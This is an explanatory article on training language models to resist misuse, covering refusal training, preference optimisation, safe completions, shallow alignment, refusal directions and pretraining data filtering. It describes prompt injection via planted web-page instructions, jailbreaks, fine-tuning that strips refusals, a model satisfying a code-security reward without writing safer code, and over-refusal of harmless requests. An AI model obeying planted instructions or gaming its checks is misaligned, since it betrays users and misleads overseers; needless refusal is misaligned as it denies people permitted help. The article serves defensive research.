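# Training language models to meet security and privacy requirements and resist misuse

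## What are security and privacy requirements for a language model?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Its developers then tune it to answer requests and act as an assistant. People use such models to write software, summarise documents and answer technical questions, but the same abilities let scammers produce thousands of fluent fraudulent emails. A model can also repeat private details from its training text or write code with security flaws. Security and privacy requirements are the standards that developers set to prevent these outcomes. Much of the work concerns misuse, which means a person deliberately using a model to harm others. Other branches of AI safety cover harm that a model causes by error or in pursuit of its own aims.

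### How developers build a model, and where a safeguard can act

Training has two stages. In pretraining, developers gather books, web pages, forum conversations and computer code, and the training process adjusts the network's parameters, also called its weights, so that it predicts each next token slightly better. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unique Security and Privacy Threats of Large Language Model* that these corpora are too large for developers to audit, so toxic and private material inevitably gets in. After pretraining, the network is good at continuing text of any kind.

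Post-training is the later stages of training, which shape how the model behaves. Developers train the model on instructions paired with good responses. They then commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare several answers to the same request and further training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. RLHF relies on human judgments because training a model to predict likely text doesn't train it to be helpful and harmless, and that goal is very hard to write down as a formula.

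Safeguards can act on a model's training data, its training, its finished weights, or the text that goes in and out. Developers can remove chosen material before the model learns from it (data filtering), or use post-training to teach the model to decline harmful requests (refusal training). If the model has already learned something dangerous, they can try to alter its weights so that it no longer has the knowledge, or no longer shows it (unlearning). They can also leave the model unchanged and check requests and answers with classifiers, which are models that sort text into harmful and harmless. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes mitigations of this kind before, during and after training. It also reports a disagreement about filtering pretraining data, in which some researchers want toxic text removed, while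 others argue that a model that has seen it is easier to correct later.

### Four requirements

The first requirement is that a model should not help attackers. If a user asks for an email made to look like it came from a pensioner's bank, so that she will type in her password, the model should decline. This requirement protects people outside the conversation from the user.

A model should also not disclose personal or confidential data. If a private person's phone number appeared once on a web page in the training data, a stranger who types in the person's name should not get the number back. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, produced email addresses and phone numbers from its training text. The people at risk often don't know their data is in the model. Companies are at risk too, since many connect a model to their internal documents, which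 a curious or hostile user may try to extract.

The third requirement concerns who has the authority to instruct the model. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page of kettle reviews, and the seller of one kettle has added a line telling any AI system to recommend his product. The assistant should treat that line as part of the page and not as an order. Here the potential victims are the user and the operator (the business that runs the service), and the adversary is whoever wrote the text. Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection.

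Finally, a model should not write insecure code. Someone who asks for a page where customers can upload photographs probably will not think to ask what happens when a stranger uploads a file designed to be saved outside the photo folder. Secure code handles that case, which protects the user and their customers from an attacker who may never use the model.

Developers need several kinds of safeguard, partly because refusing is the right response to the request for the bank email but useless for the request for an upload page.

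### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "aligning LLMs to security and privacy requirements" comes from *Identifying and Mitigating the Security Risks of Generative AI* (Barrett, Boyd and colleagues, 2024), the report from a one-day workshop that Google held in June 2023 with Stanford University and the University of Wisconsin-Madison. The report used the phrase narrowly, to mean that code completions should be secure, so that programmers don't need to be security experts to check them. Models that learn from programming forums such as Stack Overflow also learn the insecure coding practices there, and the report made fixing this a goal for the next year or two.

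The same report discusses preventing misuse in scattered passages elsewhere. The defences it lists are detectors for machine-written text, watermarks, code analysis, penetration testing (authorised attacks on a system to find its weak points), joint analysis of text and images, personalised training for people, and collaboration between people and AI. Nearly all of these help defenders against attackers who use AI, but do little to restrain the model itself. Some already had known weaknesses; for example, attacks reduced the detection rate of one watermarking scheme from 97% to 15%.

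People now use the phrase in a wider sense, closer to a passage in the report's long-term goals. In that passage, Barrett and colleagues call perfect risk mitigation "extremely challenging" and recommend several lines of defence: training that aligns the model with chosen values, then filters on inputs and outputs, with red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the safeguards fail) to complement both. Ziems and colleagues describe much the same arrangement in 2026. *Trustworthy LLMs*, a survey of what alignment should cover, treats resistance to misuse as a separate category and puts privacy violations under safety. In this wider sense, a security requirement covers what a model does for an attacker as well as the quality of the code it writes for other users.

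### Training for secure code

The narrower goal has grown into a research field, and its usual method is to score the model's code with an automated tool. A compiler checks whether a program is well formed, and a static analyser searches the source code for known dangerous patterns without running it. In *SecureCodeRL* (2026), code that passes its tests but triggers serious warnings earns a lower reward during reinforcement learning. However, a model can learn to satisfy the tool without making the program any safer. Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, trained two small models on several such rewards and then graded them with hidden tests of function and security. Every reward rose during training. The larger model scored 57% on the hidden tests when trained with the static-analysis reward from *Training Language Models to Generate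 Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (2025), and 69% when trained with a reward based on attacking the running program and observing what it did. The smaller model's hidden-test score eventually fell while its static-analysis reward was still rising.

The measured rate of vulnerabilities in model-written code depends heavily on the tasks used to test it. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading coding agents on 450 tasks drawn from 150 real vulnerabilities, with specifications that never mentioned security. Between 73.6% and 91.3% of the programs worked, but the best agent, running Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure in only 25.1% of tasks. These figures do not estimate the share of all AI-written code that is unsafe, because every task was based on a known vulnerability and the selection favoured hard cases. GPT-5.6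 Sol wrote working but insecure code in about 64% of these tasks, compared with 13% of the shorter exercises in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026). That study tested 32 models and found that newer models write safer code than their predecessors, though every model family still produces some working code that is insecure.

### Dual-use, and requirements that arrive later

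Knowledge is dual-use when it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. Barrett and colleagues trace the problem to the synthesis of ammonia, which led to both modern fertiliser and the chemical weapons of the First World War. Encryption is also dual-use, since it protects stored files but also lets ransomware lock them. A language model can't always tell the two purposes apart, because legitimate and harmful requests can have identical wording. For example, a penetration tester and an attacker may both ask which weaknesses a certain server has.

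One response is to screen users rather than their questions. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a broad release of its Astra model but at first limited the strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

New requirements also arise when models gain new abilities, such as finding weaknesses in cryptography. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, and on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography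 that protects the internet, but no immediate threat to the public. Both companies are now adding safeguards to stop their models, including the ones they use internally, from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

The rule will be awkward to apply. As the two companies point out, people come to trust a cipher when it survives repeated attempts to break it, so the forbidden activity looks very much like legitimate testing. The statement gives no details of how the safeguards work.

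### Unwilling or unable

A model may fail to explain an attack because it refuses or because it lacks the knowledge, and the difference matters when someone gets around the refusal. Refusal training mostly changes behaviour and can leave the knowledge in the weights, where a jailbreak (an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent) may still reach it. Data filtering and the more ambitious kinds of unlearning aim to produce a model that has no such knowledge to reveal. That model also cannot explain the attack to penetration testers, even those with good credentials.

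It is often hard to tell from a model's behavior whether it lacks an ability or has it and doesn't use it. For example, when Wu and colleagues added a single sentence asking for secure code, the share of tasks on which GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code that was both working and secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. Much of its earlier failure therefore came from not using an ability it had. The reminder made almost no difference on some weaknesses, such as code that reveals data it should withhold, and there the model probably lacks the skill. A test that only records what a model does without such a reminder would not distinguish these two cases.

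The distinction matters most when a developer releases a model's weights. A hosted model runs on the developer's or a provider's computers, and users reach it only through an interface, so the host can filter requests, close accounts and replace the model. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. According to Wang and colleagues, an attacker who has downloaded a model can inspect everything about it except the training data, while one using an interface can only try different inputs. Whoever runs a downloaded model can also leave off the outside filters and train the model further until it stops refusing. Only safeguards inside the weights come with the download, so their value depends on tamper resistance, which is how much further training or other alteration they withstand before they fail.

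Releasing a model openly lets universities and small companies take part in research. Barrett and colleagues favour open release for this reason, but concede that it gives adversaries the same access. Hosting a model does not isolate it completely either, because attacks developed on open chatbots have succeeded against hosted ones in work they cite.

### Two measures that need each other

The most common measure of a safeguard is the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks in a test that get past the safeguard. Its counterpart is the over-refusal rate, the share of legitimate requests that the model declines.

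Either rate is easy to make perfect on its own. On a test that mixes harmful and harmless requests, a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of 0% and an over-refusal rate of 100%. A model that answers everything has the opposite scores. Secure-code testing has the same problem. Wu and colleagues note that a program that does nothing passes every security test, so their headline figure counts only code that is secure and also works. A claim about a safeguard is informative when both rates come from the same model with the same settings.

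Even then, the results depend heavily on the details of the test. A model that rarely refuses requests for cake recipes may still wrongly refuse many questions from nurses or network administrators. An attack success rate depends on who is attacking and for how long. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 of them succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Barrett and colleagues quote an old security adage that defenders play with universal quantifiers and attackers with existential ones, meaning that a defence has to hold every time while an attacker needs only one failure. They also warn, in discussing watermarks, that a successful attack sets only a lower bound on what an adversary can do. Similarly, a low attack success rate may understate what a stronger attacker could achieve, particularly if nobody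 has tried an adaptive attack, which is one designed with knowledge of the defence.

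## How is a model trained to refuse harmful requests?

A base model, which has only been pretrained, continues whatever text it receives, including a harmful request. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) tested three open base models with eight or nine billion parameters on 420 harmful prompts from the StrongREJECT benchmark, many of them disguised. The models gave harmful answers to between 33% and 72% of the prompts. Refusal training aims to bring that share close to zero while the model still answers everything else.

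### Learning from examples

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect harmful requests, pair each with a polite refusal, and add a larger number of harmless requests with good answers. Training then makes the model more likely to produce those answers. A model writes one token at a time, so its probability of giving the whole answer y to the request x is a product:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) × …

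Here π is the model, and y₁, y₂ and y₃ are the first three tokens of the answer. Fine-tuning minimises the negative logarithm of this product, averaged over the examples.

Supervised fine-tuning takes few resources, and in *Safer-Instruct* (2023) it made models significantly less harmful by itself. But the examples contain only good answers, so the model has to infer which requests to refuse, and it can get this badly wrong. Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. The attack success rate on StrongREJECT fell from 65.5% to 34.3%, but the refusal rate on harmless prompts that sound dangerous rose from 6.0% to 59.6%, probably because the model had learned to react to alarming words more than to harm.

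### Learning from comparisons

RLHF adds information about bad answers. From many pairs of answers that people have compared, developers train a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a score r(x, y). If y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one, the reward model learns scores that make this formula fit people's choices:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability, so equal scores mean a 50% chance. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to maximise

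E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average score of the answers y that the model π gives to the training requests x. In the second term, π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, usually the product of supervised fine-tuning. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has drifted from that copy. It is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the model's own answers, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. Without that penalty, the model would move towards answers that the reward model scores too highly. If apologies scored slightly too high, for instance, the model might end up apologising in every answer.

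*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) describes an OpenAI method that breaks a safety policy into clauses and scores answers against them. Increasing the share of safety prompts during reinforcement learning made the model safer but also slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which dates from 2023, pursues the same goal without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It relies on a piece of algebra. For the model that maximises the objective above, the reward of an answer equals β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the request. That term cancels in a comparison between two answers to the same request. Putting the rest into the formula for people's choices gives a loss that developers can minimise directly, averaged over all the pairs:

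L = −log σ(β log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)])

For the request to write an email that pretends to come from a pensioner's bank, the preferred answer y⁺ is a refusal and the rejected answer y⁻ is the finished email. Suppose the starting model gives the refusal a probability of 2% and the email 8%, and β is 0.1. (The probability of any particular long answer is really far smaller, but only the ratios matter.) At the start π equals π₀, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log σ(0), or 0.69. Each training step raises the refusal's probability and lowers the email's. Once the refusal has reached 4% and the email has fallen to 2%, the difference inside σ is 0.1 × (log 2 + log 4), about 0.21, and the loss is 0.59. The updates get smaller as this difference grows, so training concentrates on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly.

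The loss depends only on the gap, so it would also be 0.59 if the refusal had dropped to 1% and the email to 0.5%. The lost probability would then have gone to answers that aren't in the data, and some of those could be harmful.

Results also depend on the preference pairs. In *Safer-Instruct*, DPO improved on supervised fine-tuning with one dataset but not with another. This may be because the two answers in each pair of the second dataset probably came from the same model and were too similar to teach much.

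SafeDPO labels each answer as safe or unsafe. When the preferred answer is safe and the rejected one is not, the loss subtracts a constant, Δ, inside σ, so the model has to open a wider gap between the two before the loss becomes small. With Δ = 1, the bank pair would start at a loss of 1.31 instead of 0.69, and the first push would be nearly 50% stronger. *Training-Free Refusal of MCP Exploits via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Halloran, 2026) reports that SafeDPO trains more stably and gives safer models than Safe RLHF, an earlier method that uses the same labels but takes three rounds of fine-tuning.

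Halloran got weaker results in his own tests, which used DPO and SafeDPO to teach five open models to refuse harmful requests to software agents. He chose requests that contained none of the usual warning words. On average, DPO raised refusal rates by a factor of 1.4 and SafeDPO by 1.6, and no model refused more than 47% of the requests. Showing the models examples of good and bad responses at the time of the request, without any training, tripled the original refusal rate on average.

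### Putting the rules in writing

In RLHF, a model learns the rules only from many individual human judgments. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, starts from a list of written principles and has a model do much of the judging. The model first answers a harmful request, criticises its answer using one of the principles, and rewrites it. Developers fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. A model then compares pairs of answers using the principles, and developers train the reward model on its choices instead of human labels of harmlessness. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as in RLHF. To change a rule, developers edit a sentence and generate new data, which is much cheaper than hiring people to compare answers again.

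OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) objects that methods of this kind use the written principles only to produce labels, so the model never studies the text and has to infer the standard from examples. Deliberative alignment instead teaches the model the text itself. It applies to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer.

Developers begin with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. They prompt it with a user's request and the relevant part of the safety policy, and record its reasoning and answer. A second model, which can also see the policy, filters out the poor responses. The developers then delete the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the remaining examples, so it learns to recall the policy and apply it. Next they use reinforcement learning, with a reward model that can also see the policy. People do not have to write or label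 any of the answers. *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* summarises the approach as constitutional AI plus chain of thought.

OpenAI published the first figures with its reasoning model o1. The system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) compared o1 with the older GPT-4o (OpenAI, 2024). On especially difficult harmful requests, o1 stayed within the policy 92% of the time and GPT-4o 71.3%. The newer model also answered more of the harmless but alarming-sounding prompts (94% against 92.4%), so the gain didn't come from refusing more. On requests that combined text and images, o1 answered 96% of the harmless ones and GPT-4o 48%, but o1's outputs were safe 96% of the time, compared with 99% for GPT-4o.

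These numbers can't isolate the effect of deliberative alignment, because o1 and GPT-4o differ in far more than their safety training. Zvi also pointed out in *On Deliberative Alignment* that the jailbreaks in these tests were essentially designed for models that don't reason about a policy, and that new ones aimed at o1's chain of thought were likely to follow. OpenAI's next reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, scored 97% and 96% on StrongREJECT, according to the *o3 and o4-mini system card*, so the test had little room left to show further progress.

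### Judging the answer instead of the request

All these methods can teach a model to sort requests into ones it should answer and ones it should refuse. Dual-use questions are hard to sort this way. For example, someone who asks for the electrical specifications needed to set off fireworks from a distance may be organising a village display or building a bomb.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) compares how two OpenAI models responded to a question of this kind. The first, o3, had learned either to refuse or to comply. It gave a complete technical answer when the question was worded neutrally, but a one-line refusal when the same request was worded slightly more suspiciously. A model trained this way may refuse to help the organiser or give the bomb-maker a complete answer.

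GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with a method called safe completions, declined to give the figures even for the neutral version. It explained why, referred the user to fire-safety standards, the manufacturer's data and certified firing systems, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for a supplier. This answer helps an organiser make progress while giving little to a bomb-maker. But it leaves out the numbers the organiser asked for, so in this case the new method produced something close to a refusal, with useful directions.

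Safe completions build on deliberative alignment. In the supervised stage the model learns three kinds of response, which are a direct answer, a high-level answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. The larger change is in reinforcement learning, where the reward for an answer is

r = h × s

Both factors run from 0 to 1. The safety score s is 1 for an answer that fully complies with the policy, 0 for a serious violation, and in between for a borderline answer. The helpfulness score h can be high because the answer does what the user asked, or because it serves the user's underlying aim in a safer way. Suppose a full technical answer to the fireworks question gets h = 1 and s = 0, a bare refusal gets h = 0.1 and s = 1, and GPT-5's kind of answer gets h = 0.6 and s = 1. The rewards are then 0, 0.1 and 0.6. If the two scores were added instead, the dangerous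 answer would get 1, almost as much as the bare refusal's 1.1.

OpenAI rewrote its policy on wrongdoing to match. The policy used to depend on whether the user seemed to be seeking advice for wrongdoing, and now depends on whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. The model can therefore answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods. It still refuses when the user states a harmful intent, such as a plan to blow up a building, even if the information requested would otherwise be allowed.

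Yuan and colleagues tested safe completions on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. They trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in the safety method, and also compared o3 with GPT-5. In the smaller model, safe completions made answers to dual-use prompts safer. Safety on benign and openly malicious prompts stayed about the same, apart from a small decline on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. GPT-5 scored 9 percentage points higher than o3 on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones, but those two models differ in many other ways.

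Helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a four-point scale. That gain comes partly from the scale itself, on which a bare refusal gets the lowest mark by definition and a refusal with safety information gets a higher one. The human evaluation is better evidence. Reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared the two versions' answers to 2,000 prompts on illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers as safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained version's. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained answer more helpful in 30%.

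When safe-completion models failed, their answers tended to be less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. A model that routinely leaves out detail reveals less when it misjudges a request. However, all of these prompts came from the developer's own collection, and the study did not test the method against adaptive attackers.

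OpenAI has kept the approach, and its *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes the safety measures for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as those for GPT-5. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a way to make refusals more useful without retraining. The method steers the model as it writes so that the model explains its refusals and offers alternatives, without changing which requests it refuses.

### Why refusals can be brittle

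The o3 example and Halloran's results show that a refusal may depend on how a request sounds. A second weakness is what Qi and colleagues named shallow safety alignment in 2025. They found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer.

The product formula for supervised fine-tuning helps explain why. Refusals nearly always open with an apology or a statement that the model can't help. After such an opening, even a base model will usually carry on refusing, because that is how such text continues. Training can therefore mostly change the first few factors of the product and leave the rest almost as they were after pretraining. DPO allows the same shortcut. In the bank example, lowering the probability of the first word alone could cut the email's probability to a quarter of its old value.

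This can mislead a tester. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a base model starts to comply with a harmful request 60% of the time and, once it has started, finishes the harmful answer 95% of the time. It then gives the full harmful answer 57% of the time. Safety training cuts the first figure to 1% but doesn't change the second, so the model now gives the full harmful answer in under 1% of ordinary tests. But if an attacker finds any way to make the model start complying, the chance of a full harmful answer is still 95%. Shallow training also helps to explain why later fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals so easily.

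One proposed remedy is to train on answers that begin badly and then recover, so that the model also learns to refuse partway through an answer. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) applies this to reasoning models. It starts chains of thought in a harmful direction and has Gemini 2.5 Flash write continuations that turn back to safety, for use in supervised fine-tuning. Because a model trained this way may also refuse harmless prompts, the evaluation measures how often it answers them as well as how well it resists attack. Qi and colleagues also proposed penalizing changes to the opening tokens during later fine-tuning, which protects the model's existing refusals but doesn't teach it to refuse later in an answer.

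Training can also target the reasoning that comes before the answer. *STAIR* applies DPO to individual steps of a model's safety reasoning. A Llama model trained this way scored 0.88 out of 1 on StrongREJECT, 0.15 above the best alternative tested. Such training may need little data. *STAR-1* used only 1,000 examples of reasoning from a written policy, and improved safety scores by an average of 40% with a 1.1% loss in reasoning ability.

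Training a model on safety reasoning doesn't remove its old unsafe behaviour. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six models of up to 14 billion parameters on safety reasoning from seven teacher models, then sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt. In a significant fraction of the cases where a single answer had been unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe. The models had learned to answer safely, but not reliably, and their unsafe answers often contained sensible-looking reasoning.

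Pathmanathan and Huang traced the failures to the student models as they were before safety training. Unsafe answers produced activations (the numbers that pass between a network's layers) closer to those of the earlier model. Choosing the one of eight answers whose activations least resembled the earlier model's cut attack success by an average of 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, and the method still helped after reinforcement learning. However, it requires generating eight answers for every request, and it lowered average scores in mathematics and general knowledge by about 8% and 11%, which they call minimal. OpenAI's models are far larger and learn from their own reasoning instead of a teacher's, so they may have a weaker form of this fault or none at all.

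### What refusal looks like inside a model

Studies of activations show more directly what refusal training changes. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues subtracted a model's average activations on harmless prompts from its average activations on harmful ones, which gave a direction in the space of activations. Shifting the activations along this direction makes refusal more likely, and shifting them the opposite way makes it less likely. Nguyen and colleagues summarise work by other researchers, who found that as few as 5% of neurons can account for over 90% of the causal effect on safety behaviour. If refusals depend on so little of the network, damage to a small part of it could disable them.

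Nguyen and colleagues tested whether these findings depend on the training method. They trained three base models using ordinary supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning with written reasoning before each decision, and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), a method related to DPO that needs no frozen reference model. In each cell below, the first figure is the attack success rate on StrongREJECT and the second is the share of harmless prompts that sound alarming that the model refused.

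| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.5% / 6.0% | 72.1% / 0.4% | 33.3% / 17.2% |
| Supervised | 34.3% / 59.6% | 31.0% / 36.0% | 7.4% / 62.4% |
| Supervised with reasoning | 6.7% / 42.8% | 7.9% / 0.8% | 4.3% / 24.0% |
| ORPO | 1.2% / 34.4% | 0.0% / 31.6% | 3.8% / 32.0% |

Gemma with reasoning seems to offer the best trade-off here, but 38.6% of 2,000 adversarial prompts from another benchmark, WildJailbreak, still succeeded against it, compared with 3.4% for Gemma with ORPO. Some of ORPO's advantage may come from its data. ORPO requires pairs of answers, so the model was trained on different prompts.

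Training with reasoning had the most distinctive effect inside the networks. In all three models, supervised fine-tuning and ORPO produced refusal directions that were more similar to each other than to the one produced by training with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, supervised fine-tuning and ORPO made the refusal signal peak within a band of layers and then decline, while training with reasoning made it build up gradually through the network.

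Which components influenced refusal also depended on the base model. After ordinary fine-tuning, the most influential component in Llama was a single attention head (a part that moves information between tokens), which worked against refusal. In Gemma, supervised fine-tuning and ORPO spread refusal fairly evenly over the components tested. Under every training method, Qwen relied on its MLP blocks, which process each token position separately.

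These differences affect whether developers can repair a model afterwards. Pushing Gemma's activations towards refusal lowered the attack success rate of the reasoning-trained version by up to 18.8 percentage points and hardly affected its general knowledge. Pushing the ORPO version away from refusal reduced its over-refusal from 31.2% to 20.4%, while attacks succeeded only slightly more often. In Llama, a mild push cut the supervised version's score on a knowledge test from 35.5% to 16.5%, and a stronger one cut it to zero. Refusal and factual recall seem to rely on some of the same internal mechanisms in that model.

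Nguyen and colleagues wanted refusals that don't depend on a few components, that developers can strengthen without making the model less capable, and that small edits can correct. None of the methods achieved all three. They warn against treating current post-training as a reliable defence, especially where security is critical. The evidence comes from models of eight or nine billion parameters, and some of it is noisy. When they ran the same Gemma model twice under matched conditions, 18 of 256 harmless prompts switched from a refusal to an answer.

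Frontier developers don't rely on trained refusals alone. In September 2026 OpenAI described its safeguards as layers, with refusals inside the model, classifiers around it, and later detection of abuse. For GPT-6 Astra it put more effort into the model itself. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI credits new training techniques for the gain. The other layers have to deal with the 8.5% that Astra didn't refuse. A note added to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions, about its alignment tests, that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

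## Does removing dangerous material from training data work?

The case for filtering dangerous material out of training data is that a jailbreak can get past a model's refusals but can't extract knowledge the model never learned. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, gives the example of a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb. Such a model is unlikely to help anyone who wants one, even if it never refuses.

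Filtering dangerous material out of training data appeals most for open-weight models, whose other safeguards are easy to remove. Some companies already do it. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of the pretraining data for its open-weight model. But Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told the magazine that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining. Most of the detailed public evidence comes from much smaller models.

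### Filtering a training set and starting from scratch

The most thorough public test concerns biology that could be relevant to weapons. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a two-stage filter so that a fast check could handle most of the text and a slower one the rest.

A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracted key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on worrying biological subjects. A program then searched every document in the training data for these terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the pretraining documents, went straight into the training set. This stage needs only simple text matching, but it makes crude mistakes, since a news story about food poisoning could easily contain two of the terms.

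A classifier then checked the flagged documents. It was a small language model trained on 198,184 labelled examples to distinguish dangerous biology from ordinary biology and other text. It gave each document a probability of being dangerous, and the program discarded those above a threshold. Because the classifier processed only flagged documents, it used about 0.83% as much computation as training the main model.

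O'Brien and colleagues then pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each with a main phase of 500 billion tokens of web text and a final phase of 50 billion tokens with more specialised and instructive material. They trained one model on the unfiltered text. The "strong" filter removed every document the blocklist had flagged, without using the classifier. This came to 8.42% of documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the final one. The "weak" filter used the classifier to keep some of the flagged documents in the final phase, which lowered the share removed there to 4.96%. The filtered models were trained on slightly more than one pass of their remaining text, so that every model was trained on the same number of tokens.

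The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology.

### What the biology test measures

The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions written by subject experts. The questions test this knowledge indirectly, through facts that are closely related to weapons work but harmless in themselves. For example, one asks which viral vector transfers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells, something a gene therapist would know.

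Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The researchers trained the unfiltered model only until it reached about 50%. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so a model could come close without any knowledge of biology. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a harder version with 1,076 questions, in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare the options. On this version the filtered models performed at chance. On the multiple-choice version they scored lower than the unfiltered model, but higher than models treated after training with circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text.

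A low score suggests that a model lacks some background facts, but neither a low score nor a high one can show whether the model would help someone build a weapon. That may depend on interpreting images, using tools or working through a long series of practical problems. The filter also suited the test unusually well, because the blocklist terms came from documents that the benchmark's makers had collected on the same subjects. A developer worried about some other danger would first have to decide what belongs on the list.

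In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar experiment with all four CBRN categories (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) and found a smaller effect. They compared six ways of spotting harmful documents. Because they had no labelled documents, they tested these on harmful and harmless examples written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written rules was the best classifier, but it cost too much to run over a whole pretraining corpus, so they filtered with a far smaller fine-tuned model that was almost as accurate. When they added the larger model as a second check, filtering slightly increased the trained model's CBRN knowledge, perhaps because real documents differ from the synthetic ones.

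The best filter reduced accuracy on the harmful questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction because the margin over random guessing shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8. But the unfiltered model had little of this knowledge to begin with, and the filtered model still scored above chance. They found no significant loss in performance on prose, code, general knowledge or ordinary chemistry and biology. They did not test whether fine-tuning could restore the lost knowledge.

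### How long the ignorance lasts

Resistance to fine-tuning is the crucial test for an open-weight model. To simulate an attack, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the 24,453 biology documents in two full passes. The filtered models resisted for the whole attack, which ran for about 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within several hundred steps. One of these, circuit breaking, wore off even when the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The filtered models learned nothing more about the dangerous subjects from the same articles.

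Three hundred million tokens is only about 0.05% of the models' pretraining data, and the attack took 17 hours on two graphics processors. An attacker who can run 100 training steps can almost certainly run 10,000. O'Brien and colleagues argue that finding good text to train on would be harder. The WMDP datasets and tests together cost over $200,000 to make, even though they are fairly harmless, and assembling truly hazardous documents would take rarer expertise. This argument is plausible, but nobody has worked out how much text an attacker would need, or of what quality.

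The researchers also tried to strengthen the effect by teaching the models false biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the dangerous documents with errors, then mixed these versions into the final phase of training. The false documents gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' scores, possibly by teaching the models enough biological vocabulary to guess better.

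### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found a more effective use for the discarded documents. Their method pushes the model away from a subject while it is still learning everything else. Ordinary pretraining adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss ℓ, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. In simplified form, each step is

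θ ← θ − η ∇ℓ(θ; retained text)

Here η is the size of the step and ∇ℓ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. After every 50 such steps, DETER takes one step the other way, using text that the filter removed:

θ ← θ + cη ∇ℓ(θ; removed text)

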